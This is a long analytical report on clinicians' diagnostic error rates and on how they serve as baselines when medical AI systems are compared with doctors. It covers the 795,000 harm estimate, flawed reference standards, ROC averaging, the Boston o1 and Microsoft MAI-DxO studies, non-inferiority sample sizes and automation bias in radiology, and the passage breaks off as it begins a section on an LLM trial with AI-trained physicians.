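In recent studies, second readers disagreed with about 14% of radiology reports. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants checked 993 CT and MRI reports that trainees had written over 21 overnight shifts. They disagreed with 14.5% of the reports, but only 5.6% had a discrepancy that would have changed the patient's care, and 1.8% had a major discrepancy. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found discrepancies in 14% of 1,250 CT scans and major discrepancies in 6%.

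These are rates of disagreement. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* explains that a disagreement is an error only if a suitable reference standard shows that one reading was wrong. A second reading overcounts errors when the consultant is mistaken or the case is a matter of opinion, and it misses anything both readers overlooked.

### Actors, claims and incident reports

Researchers sometimes send actors, known as standardised patients, to clinics with a scripted illness. Because the researchers wrote the script, they know the right diagnosis without relying on the doctor's notes. Newman-Toker describes a study by Schwartz and colleagues in which doctors' notes revealed just 5% of the costs of inappropriate tests and treatments. That figure is a share of costs, not of errors, but it suggests that many errors don't show up in charts.

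Actors playing patients cannot fake a tumour or an abnormal blood test, and they are poorly suited to illnesses that unfold over months. Their scripts may also overstate how often clinicians err in everyday practice if researchers write them to include a trap. But actors allow a fair comparison between clinicians, because everyone faces the same case.

Malpractice claims are much less useful for estimating rates. Diagnosis accounted for 22% of paid US claims involving hospital patients over nearly 13 years, according to *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*. It accounted for 63% of claims against family doctors in the UK, according to *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*. Neither percentage is an error rate, because claims records do not count correctly diagnosed patients. They also omit errors that did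 no harm or led to no claim, and they overrepresent the most serious injuries.

Incident reports depend on staff volunteering their mistakes. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) point out in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* that these reports capture only a fraction of the events that record review finds, and may miss serious ones. Doctors seem more forthcoming in surveys. In one survey cited by Singh and colleagues, 54% of 726 paediatricians said they made a diagnostic error at least once or twice a month.

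### The estimate of 795,000 deaths and disabilities

Newman-Toker and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence to estimate that 371,000 Americans die and 424,000 become permanently disabled each year after a missed or delayed diagnosis, a total of 795,000. They began with 15 dangerous diseases, all vascular events, infections or cancers, and made the same calculation for each.

For stroke, they multiplied 952,000 cases a year by a miss rate of 17.5% to get about 166,000 missed strokes. Most studies of missed strokes don't report how many patients came to serious harm, so they took the average for all diseases, 30.8% of errors, and adjusted it for severity using malpractice claims. The adjustment for stroke works out to a factor of about 1.8, which implies serious harm in a little over half of the missed cases, or about 94,000 people.

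The 15 diseases together accounted for 403,000 serious harms. Newman-Toker and colleagues then added other vascular events, infections and cancers, assuming that clinicians miss them at the average rate for the listed diseases in the same category. This raised the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harm to these three categories, so they divided by 0.758 to reach 795,000. Almost half of that final figure therefore comes from diseases whose own miss rates were not used in the calculation.

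Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues focus on the share of errors that caused serious harm, 30.8%, which affects every line of the calculation. It comes from 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors in five studies. Two of the studies asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to remember the ones that ended badly. Two others used triggers, which select patients who are more likely to have been harmed. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably understated the harm. Overall, 30.8% looks more likely to be too high than too low.

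Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object to counting secondary diagnoses, the conditions a hospital records in addition to the main reason for a stay. Missing a secondary condition is likely to do less harm, and US hospitals have a financial incentive to record many of them. Counting only main diagnoses reduces the estimate to 549,000, which they consider closer to the truth. They would also say that errors contributed to these harms rather than caused them, since many of the patients were already very ill and might have died anyway.

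Some researchers doubt that totals of this size are possible. Physician's Weekly quotes Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods, who found it "very hard to believe" an earlier estimate that implied medical error causes one in ten US deaths. The 371,000 deaths from diagnostic error alone would be 14.1% of all US deaths in 2014, or 9.8% when counting only main diagnoses. Newman-Toker and colleagues respond that hospital autopsies suggest a broadly similar share. The true total could well be below 549,000, but the critics accept that diagnostic error harms a very large number of people.

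In 2025, Newman-Toker raised the estimate to about 909,000 by applying more recent counts of medical visits, but this adds no new evidence about how often doctors are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites the original 795,000 as the baseline against which people propose LLMs for diagnosis. That figure is a good reason to look for something better than current practice, but a hospital cannot use it to judge whether a particular LLM is accurate enough, because it counts harms across a whole country. The risk of serious harm is below 0.1% per medical visit.

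### How much the rate varies

The miss rates that Newman-Toker and colleagues collected for individual diseases are more useful as baselines than their national total.

| Disease | Share of cases missed or delayed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% | 1.0–2.2% |
| Breast cancer | 8.9% | 8.5–26.3% |
| Sepsis | 9.9% | 2.8–20.6% |
| Stroke | 17.5% | 9.5–27.3% |
| Lung cancer | 22.5% | 11.3–37.8% |
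| Aortic aneurysm or dissection | 35.6% | 21.0–51.7% |
| Spinal abscess | 62.1% | 54.6–69.2% |

Newman-Toker attributes the low rate of missed heart attacks to decades of work by hospitals, including better blood tests, standard protocols for chest pain and financial incentives. Error rates also depend on symptoms. Emergency departments miss stroke about 14 times as often when the patient is dizzy as when the patient has muscle weakness. For cancer, the rate depends on how long a delay researchers count as an error. It can be below 10% if they count only long delays and above 50% if they also count short ones.

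Clinicians missed about 11% of cases across all the dangerous diseases in the study. Medical experts generally consider a miss rate of 0.5–1% acceptable, according to Newman-Toker and colleagues. An AI system held to that standard could miss at most a tenth as many cases as clinicians do now.

Diagnostic error rates from different settings are hard to compare because they measure different things. Newman-Toker gives 7.2% for hospital inpatients, 5.2% for emergency departments and 6.3% for primary care, but the inpatient figure counts only harmful errors and the primary care figure is a rate per patient over a year. The evidence on US emergency departments is also thin. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that a government report suggesting 7.4 million misdiagnosed emergency patients a year extrapolated its overall estimates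 from four small studies in other countries.

Error rates also vary by task within a single specialty. Lenskjold and colleagues cite rates of 3–6% for general X-rays and 10–14% for knee osteoarthritis. The clinician's condition matters too. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with major errors. However, the physicians reported their own errors, and exhausted people may judge themselves more harshly.

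### When experts disagree

Garland also had experts rate 5,000 chest X-rays. According to *Let us talk about mistakes*, different readers disagreed in 30% of cases, and the same reader gave a different answer the second time in 21%. When a question has a yes or no answer, one of two disagreeing readers must be wrong, so two readers who disagree on 30% of films have an average error rate of at least 15%. Two radiologists with error rates of 3–5% could disagree on at most 10% of films, so Garland's films must have been harder to read than those in routine practice, or his readers less accurate.

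This is a problem for anyone who uses experts as the reference standard. Suppose a reader is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reference standard in a share *r*, and neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. On a yes/no task, an evaluation records an error whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error = *e*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *e*)

If a reader is wrong in 4% of cases and the standard is wrong in 5%, then in 1,000 cases the reader makes 40 mistakes and the standard 50, with 2 in common. Comparing the reader's answers with the standard detects 38 of the reader's mistakes but also marks 48 correct answers as wrong. The measured error rate is therefore 8.6%, more than twice the true rate.

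With the same standard, a perfect reader would appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and no AI system could pass a test that required fewer errors than that. The faulty standard also makes improvement look smaller. If a reader halved their true error rate from 4% to 2%, the measured rate would fall only from 8.6% to 6.8%.

If researchers know the standard's error rate, *r*, they can calculate an algorithm's true error rate by subtracting *r* from the measured rate and dividing by 1 − 2*r*. The Copenhagen knee algorithm had a measured error rate of 13%. If the experts it was compared with were wrong in 5% of cases, its true rate would be about 9%. If they were wrong in 10%, it would be under 4%. Researchers would need a better standard than expert opinion to tell which figure is right.

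All of this assumes that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, but a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. If the 50 mistakes in the standard included all 40 of the reader's, the reader would appear to have made only 10 errors, a rate of 1% instead of the true 4%. The 3–5% figure for everyday radiology may be too low for this reason where it rests on radiologists checking each other. An AI system trained on radiologists' answers could also appear more accurate than it is, because it could share their mistakes.

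### Matching the rate to the task

A clinician error rate can serve as a baseline for an AI system's error rate if both rates come from the same kind of patients and count the same kind of mistake. For several tasks, a clinician error rate is available that makes a reasonable starting point, but each of these rates has a serious weakness.

| AI system's task | Closest human rate | Main weakness |
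|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an ordinary day's scans | 3–5% of readings | Hides how many abnormal scans radiologists miss |
| Drafting overnight CT and MRI reports | 5.6% with a discrepancy that would change care | Treats the consultant as always right |
| Detecting stroke | 17.5% of strokes missed | Leaves out false alarms |
| Advising doctors in primary care | 2.4% of visits | Relies on what doctors wrote down |
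| Looking for missed diagnoses in general hospital patients | 7.2% with a harmful error | Comes from one hospital and omits harmless errors |

Newman-Toker observes that most studies of diagnostic error, not just those of stroke, ignore or severely undercount false positives, including the harm from unnecessary tests and treatment. These studies can therefore suggest a minimum sensitivity for an AI system but not a minimum specificity.

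Autopsies and malpractice claims are better for deciding which diseases to test an AI system on than for setting the error rate it should be held to. For a chatbot that talks to patients, scripted cases are probably the best source of a baseline, since researchers can give the chatbot and the clinicians the same script and mark both against the same answer.

A single figure for all medical AI would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Suppose a regulator set it at 5%, close to several of the rates above. An AI system that missed 5% of strokes would miss far fewer than clinicians do now, but one that missed 5% of heart attacks would miss more than three times as many as they do. A system that misread 5% of the 1,000 films in the earlier example could miss 50 of the 120 abnormal ones.

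## AI and clinicians tested on the same cases

Published clinician error rates are uncertain baselines, because the patients an AI system will see may be easier or harder to diagnose than those in the study. A head-to-head test removes that problem by giving the AI and a group of clinicians the same cases and marking both against the same reference standard. Errors in that standard can still distort the scores, as can the choice of cases, the information each side receives and the way researchers average the clinicians' results.

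### Setting up the comparison

Researchers can take a consecutive sample, meaning every eligible patient who arrives over some period, which has the usual mix of sick and well people. For a rare disease this requires very many patients, so they often enrich the sample with people already known to have the disease. An enriched sample can still give a reasonable estimate of sensitivity and specificity, but not of how often a positive result will be right in practice. Suppose a clinician or AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. If half the people in the sample have the disease, 89% of those flagged will have it, but if 6 in 1,000 have it, only 5% of those flagged will.

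Enrichment can also change how clinicians behave. A radiologist who knows that half the scans are abnormal may search harder or flag more scans than on an ordinary day, while software with a fixed cut-off does not adjust to the share of abnormal scans.

Giving the AI and the radiologist identical information is the right way to test which interprets an image better. But a radiologist at work can usually look up the patient's history and earlier scans. A test that withholds these understates the radiologist's normal performance, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to use the AI.

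Clinicians taking the test should not know how the cases turned out, and whoever marks the answers should not know which came from the AI. Blinding the markers matters most when marking requires judgement, such as when the answer is a written list of possible diagnoses.

### Four chest X-ray tools in Denmark

*Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Danish study in which Louis Plesner and colleagues ran four commercial AI tools on 2,040 consecutive chest X-rays from four hospitals. They compared the results with reports that 72 radiologists had written during ordinary care, so the radiologists had their normal advantages. About a third of the X-rays showed at least one of three problems: airspace disease (a pattern that pneumonia can cause), a collapsed lung, or fluid around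 the lungs.

The tools found roughly as much disease as the radiologists did, although their sensitivity varied widely, from 63% to 90% for a collapsed lung. The larger difference was in false alarms. When a radiologist reported a collapsed lung, the patient had one 96% of the time, compared with 56–86% for the tools. For airspace disease, at least half of the tools' alarms were false. In one 78-year-old, every tool reported a skin fold as a collapsed lung, while the radiologist's report was correct.

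The tools saw only the image, so this was an unequal test of skill at reading X-rays, but a reasonable test of whether a hospital could let one of them work alone. Plesner concluded that it could not. The number of false alarms also depended on the cut-offs the manufacturers had chosen.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Plesner expected that tools that combined the image with the patient's history and earlier scans could be much stronger, but said that none existed yet. LLMs can read a patient's history, but the most prominent comparisons of 2026 tested them on text, with any scans already described in words.

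### Averaging the clinicians

Because clinicians differ, researchers usually test several and report an average. Averaging their sensitivities and specificities separately makes clinicians look worse than they are, as Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) explain in *Docs are ROCs*. They cite a review in which at least 70% of the publications comparing AI with clinicians used averages of this kind.

The title refers to the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the sensitivity a reader or system achieves at each rate of false alarms. The AUC is the area under this curve. The curve bends because finding the last few sick patients produces far more false alarms than finding the first few. Two equally skilled doctors can be at different points on the same curve if one flags patients readily and the other only when nearly certain. Because the curve bends, the average of their two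 positions falls below it.

The invented example in the table assumes that the signs of disease follow bell curves of equal width in sick and well people.

| | Sick patients found (of 100) | Well patients cleared (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 95 | 60 |
| Strict doctor | 60 | 95 |
| Average of the two | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Equally skilled doctor with a middling threshold | 83 | 83 |
| AI system | 80 | 80 |

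The AI beats the doctors' average on both measures, yet it is worse than either doctor at telling sick patients from well ones. If its developers raised its cut-off until it cleared 95 well patients, as the strict doctor did, it would find about 52 sick patients, while that doctor found 60. If they lowered the cut-off until it cleared as many well patients as the cautious doctor, it would find about 92 sick patients, while that doctor found 95.

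Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend fitting a curve through the individual clinicians' results, using methods that statisticians developed for combining separate studies. They did this for several well-known AI papers, including one in which the average result of 22 dermatologists judging skin lesions fell below the AI's curve. The fitted curve gave the dermatologists an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the AI. Only four of the 22 performed worse than the average dermatologist in the original paper.

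CheXNet's developers reported that their system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays was significantly better than four radiologists. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer later estimated the radiologists' AUC at 0.73, but with so few radiologists, the uncertainty interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83, which easily includes CheXNet's 0.77. Researchers who account for the number of cases but not the number of clinicians when calculating uncertainty will often find a significant difference where the evidence for one is weak.

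These reanalyses have weaknesses too. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the data off published graphs by eye. The AUC also includes parts of the fitted curves that lie beyond the thresholds the clinicians used. The evidence that separate averaging favours the AI is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that advantage.

Even a correct average hides differences between clinicians. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, an AI system for primary care, with eight physicians who each answered about 30 cases. Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference answer more often than any physician's, but its advantage ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points, or about two to 14 cases in 30. The confidence intervals for some of these gaps included zero. A clinic whose doctors perform like the physician with the smallest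 gap would have much less to gain than the average suggests.

### Emergency patients in Boston

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in five experiments on written cases and a sixth on real emergency patients.

The written cases included 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). An early version of the model, o1-preview, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and put it first in 52%. On five cases about patient management, its median score was 89%, while physicians using conventional resources such as web searches had scored 34%. Those physicians had taken part in an earlier study, so their answers and the model's were not marked together.

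LLMs may have read published cases during training. To check for this, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's accuracy on puzzles from before and after its training data ended. It was 79.8% on the older puzzles and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the percentages imply that only 34 puzzles were new. With so few, the true drop could have been more than 20 points, so the result is weak evidence that memory did not help the model.

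This problem doesn't affect the emergency cases because the patients' records were private. For the sixth experiment, researchers took what staff had recorded about 76 patients at three stages: when a nurse first assessed them, after an emergency doctor had seen them, and when they were admitted to a ward or intensive care. They gave the same text to o1 and to two experienced physicians, who each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table shows for how many patients the list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

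| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not on admission, when o1 was right about two more patients than Physician 1. The physicians differed from each other by seven patients at that stage. Two people cannot represent physicians in general, and a different pair might have had a noticeably larger or smaller gap with o1.

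The blinding worked well. Software rewrote all the lists in the same format. Asked to guess whether each list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. Marking still involved a lot of judgement, since the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers chose the patients and the information. Both physicians specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. On admission, the text included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so o1 and the two physicians were partly reviewing the treating doctors' diagnosis. That may be one reason the gap narrowed. It also means nobody compared o1 with the doctors who had examined the patients.

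The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample. Emergency departments send many people home, and a system that suspected serious illness in all of them would do a lot of harm that this test could not detect. The scoring also did not penalize wrong suggestions. A list with the right diagnosis fifth could earn full marks, although a doctor who took the other four seriously might order several unnecessary tests. The percentages in the table are therefore closer to sensitivity than to overall accuracy, and the study did not measure anything equivalent to specificity.

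In 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than physicians listed. Unlike the NOHARM benchmark, the study did not grade wrong answers by the harm they could cause.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion from text, not to make real-time decisions about a patient. Brodeur and colleagues say much the same, and add that emergency doctors often have to decide where to send a patient and what to do immediately, before they have a diagnosis.

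OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and had replaced it well before the study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Current models would probably score higher on the same cases, but they would still need testing on patients who turned out to be healthy.

### Microsoft's diagnostic puzzles

Doctors rarely receive all the relevant facts at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at Microsoft in which the doctor or AI has to ask for them. Each of its 304 NEJM puzzles began with two or three sentences about the patient, after which the participant could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An LLM with access to the full case revealed only what the participant had asked for, and invented plausible results for tests that the published case did not mention. Another LLM marked the final answer. Physicians checked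 112 of its decisions and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, for example, while another looks for evidence against the most likely one. The most accurate version solved 85.5% of the puzzles. Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain, who attempted only the 56 most recent puzzles, solved 19.9% on average, and the best solved 41%. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced a success rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

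The physicians had a median of 12 years in practice, but they could not use search engines, other online sources or LLMs. All were generalists, who would normally refer a patient with a baffling illness to a specialist, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Microsoft had a good reason to ban searches, because the physicians could have found the published answers online, but the ban made the comparison a poor guide to how doctors perform at work.

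A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addressed part of this objection. It included physicians who could consult reference materials and added 325 emergency department records, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

| Version and cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, NEJM puzzles without outside resources | 85.5% | 19.9% |
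| 2026, NEJM puzzles with reference materials | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 2026, emergency department records | 80.3% | 46.8% |

In the first comparison, MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as the physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it was "more than twice" as accurate in the new version. The critics were therefore right that the first comparison exaggerated the gap, but 47 points on the same kind of puzzle is still a very large gap. Reference materials may not explain all of the physicians' improvement, because other parts of the test could have changed too.

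A more serious limitation is that NEJM's editors choose the puzzles because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. A doctor who assumes that a headache is probably harmless will do badly on these puzzles but quite well in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the advantage extends to everyday illness.

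Counting the cost of tests helps guard against a system that simply orders everything. The physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case. One version of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy at about $2,400 per case. The version that reached the headline accuracy of 85.5% spent $7,184 per case, more than twice as much as the physicians.

Nori and colleagues also ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team of generalists and specialists. The team seems the better comparison for these diagnostic puzzles, since no hospital would leave such a patient to a single generalist.

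### Showing that an AI system is no worse

A 47-point lead is obvious without elaborate statistics. When an AI system and clinicians perform similarly, researchers need a rule for deciding whether the AI is good enough, usually non-inferiority or superiority.

To compare sensitivity, for example, researchers subtract the clinicians' sensitivity from the AI's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. With a margin of five percentage points, the AI is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above −5 and superior if it lies above zero. The examples in the table are invented.

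| AI's sensitivity minus clinicians' | 95% confidence interval | Non-inferior? | Superior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | +1.5 to +8.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | −3.5 to +3.5 | Yes | No |
| −2 points | −5.5 to +1.5 | No | No |
| 0, in a small study | −10 to +10 | No | No |
| −2 points, in a very large study | −3 to −1 | Yes | No |

In the small study, the AI and the clinicians tied, but the AI fails because the true difference could be as bad as −10. In the very large study, the AI is clearly worse than the clinicians but passes because the gap is smaller than the margin. "Non-inferior" can therefore describe a system that researchers have shown to be slightly inferior.

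In Brodeur and colleagues' study, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than physicians with conventional resources on six diagnostic cases, with an interval of −0.4 to +40.9. This narrowly fails a rule that requires superiority, because the interval includes zero. It would have met a rule that requires only non-inferiority if the researchers had fixed a five-point margin in advance, though only for cases like those six.

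### How many patients a test needs

Suppose researchers expect the AI and the clinicians each to find 85% of sick patients, and they choose a margin of five points. They want no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is exactly five points worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. The second figure is the study's power. If the AI reads one group of patients and the clinicians read another, the number of sick patients in each group must be about:

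*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 800

The 0.05 is the margin, the 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.15 gives the variance of a result that is right 85% of the time, and the 2 is there because both groups vary.

With 800 sick patients in each group, the confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the observed difference. The AI passes if it is no more than about 1.5 points behind. An equally good system will pass about 80% of the time and fail by chance the other 20%.

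If 6 in 1,000 people have the disease, finding 800 sick patients requires screening about 133,000 people per group. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple that number to about 533,000. Showing that an AI system is almost exactly as good as clinicians can therefore be much harder than showing that it is a lot better.

Testing both sides on the same patients makes the study smaller. Patients whom both find, or both miss, contribute nothing to the difference between them, so the uncertainty comes only from the patients on whom one is right and the other wrong. If *d* is the share of sick patients in that position, the total number needed is:

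*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* ÷ 0.05²

Suppose the AI and the clinicians each miss 15% of sick patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, *d* is 25.5%. If they mostly miss the same patients, *d* is lower. For example, if both miss the same 10% of patients, each misses another 5% alone, and *d* is 10%.

| Design | Sick patients in total | People screened in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1,600 | 267,000 |
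| Same patients, unrelated mistakes | 800 | 133,000 |
| Same patients, mostly shared mistakes | 314 | 52,000 |

Researchers have to estimate *d* before they start, and if they guess too low, the study may be too small. The calculation also treats the clinicians' sensitivity as a single figure. If sensitivity varies a lot between clinicians, the study needs more clinicians as well, and adding patients will not make up for having only two or three.

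Using the same patients works well for scans, because a radiologist and an AI system can read the same image without affecting each other. It does not work for studying what happens to patients afterwards, since a hospital cannot both admit someone and send them home. Researchers could also use archives to collect 314 scans from people already known to have the disease, instead of screening 52,000 people, but they would then have an enriched sample, with all its drawbacks.

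### Who chooses the margin

The study's designers, who may include the AI's manufacturer, choose the margin. A regulator or a journal can object to the choice, but no formula can determine how many extra missed cases are acceptable. Among 800 sick people, a five-point margin allows the AI to miss up to 40 more cases than the clinicians would. A health service might accept that risk if the AI gave everyone a result the same day, or if there was nobody else to read the scans. The Swedish survey respondents, who wanted AI to miss fewer emergencies than a nurse does, would presumably have rejected any margin.

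Researchers also need a margin for specificity, or a system could pass by flagging everyone. Testing specificity adds few patients to a screening study, since nearly everyone screened is well. But the margin has to be much narrower than the one for sensitivity, because a drop of five percentage points among 132,000 well people would mean 6,600 more false alarms.

Margins can also add up when each new system is compared only with the last. Suppose clinicians find 85% of sick patients, and a hospital replaces them with a system that finds 81%, then one that finds 77%, then one that finds 73%. Each system could pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, even though the share of sick patients found had fallen by 12 percentage points overall. Comparing every new system with the original clinicians would prevent this, as long as some clinicians were still doing the task.

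### Patients and conditions outside the test

Even a study large enough to compare overall accuracy may include hardly anyone with a particular rare disease. If a condition affects 1 in 100 emergency patients, a random sample of 76 has a 47% chance of including nobody who has it. A sample the size of the Danish one would include about two people with a condition that affects 1 in 1,000. Adding rare cases to the sample helps, but only for the diseases researchers think to include.

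Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in some groups of patients. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the Boston study did not analyse where or for whom the model failed, so its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who do not speak English. The sample of 76 patients was also too small to test this. If eight of them spoke little English and o1 was right about six of those eight, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 40% to 93%. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a European medical AI model, doubted that results from Boston are very relevant to a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department.

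Tests differ from ordinary work for both clinicians and AI systems. Clinicians taking a test have no other patients waiting and know that their mistakes will harm nobody. An AI system often receives cases that clinicians have already tidied up, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that this may overstate how well it would do with messier records. Their emergency experiment used unedited notes, which makes it more realistic than the puzzles, but a nurse or doctor had still decided what to ask the patient and what to write down. An AI system that had to gather those facts itself could miss some of them.

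## How clinicians' errors change when they use AI

Head-to-head tests show how an AI system and clinicians perform separately. Most medical AI gives advice that clinicians can accept or reject, so the number of errors that reach patients also depends on which advice they accept.

Clinicians can rely on AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. Drawing on research in aviation and monitoring, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people with this bias overlook problems that a system failed to flag and act on its incorrect advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

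### From the AI's error rate to the patient's

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 8% of cases. Clinicians who use it accept its wrong advice 70% of the time, and they still make an error 5% of the time when its advice is right. Without it, they would be wrong in 15% of cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

| AI's advice | Patients | What clinicians do | Patients with a wrong final answer |
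|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | Accept 70% of it | 56 |
| Right | 920 | Turn 5% of it into an error | 46 |
| All | 1,000 | | 102 |

The team is wrong in 10.2% of cases, which is better than the clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The clinicians corrected 24 of the AI's errors and added 46 of their own. If *a* is the AI's error rate, *w* the share of wrong advice that still ends in an error, and *r* the share of right advice that clinicians turn into an error, then:

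team error = *a* × *w* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Clinicians improve on the AI only if they correct more errors than they add, which happens when *a* is greater than *r* ÷ (1 − *w* + *r*), or 14.3% in this example. The same clinicians would therefore reduce errors when using an AI that errs in 20% of cases, but add errors when using one that errs in 8%. To break even with the 8% system, they would have to correct about 58% of its errors instead of 30%, or wrongly change only 2.6% of its right answers instead of 5%. Clinicians using the AI would make fewer errors than both the AI alone and clinicians alone only if the AI's error rate were between 14.3% and 15.4%.

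A 2025 review of 52 studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The formula would predict this result for accurate systems whose users overrule them fairly often.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a French experiment in which four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms from a cancer-enriched sample. The first readings were made by either an AI system or another radiologist, and 446 of 1,760 (25.3%) were wrong. The second readers left 52% of those errors uncorrected and turned 5.2% of the correct readings into errors, so the final error rate was 17.1%. If fewer than about 10% of the first readings had been wrong, second readers with the same rates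 would have introduced more errors than they corrected.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

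| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With these figures, the formula gives an error rate across the 40 mammograms of about 38% for inexperienced radiologists and about 29% for very experienced ones. The supposed AI was wrong 30% of the time. Even when it was right, the radiologists were wrong about a fifth of the time, so blind acceptance was not their only problem.

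The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages to practice, because the AI was simulated. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment could not show how many of the same mistakes the radiologists would have made without one.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment, published in July 2026, that did include unaided readings. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten mammography readers read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so the share they missed more than doubled. Eye-tracking showed that they also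 looked at these mammograms slightly less intently with the tool.

By contrast, readers did better with the AI on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, with their specificity rising from 21% to 39%. Some of the marks carried low suspicion scores, which may have reassured the readers. Chen's team concluded that manufacturers should give priority to reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false alarm but have no prompt to look for a cancer the AI has missed. The size of either effect in ordinary screening is uncertain, since the study had only 14 cases of each kind and chose them because the AI was wrong about them.

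### Physicians trained to question an LLM

Radiologists in these experiments saw a suggestion on every case, whether they wanted one or not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) tested whether physicians with AI training would be misled by advice they were free to ignore. The trial included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

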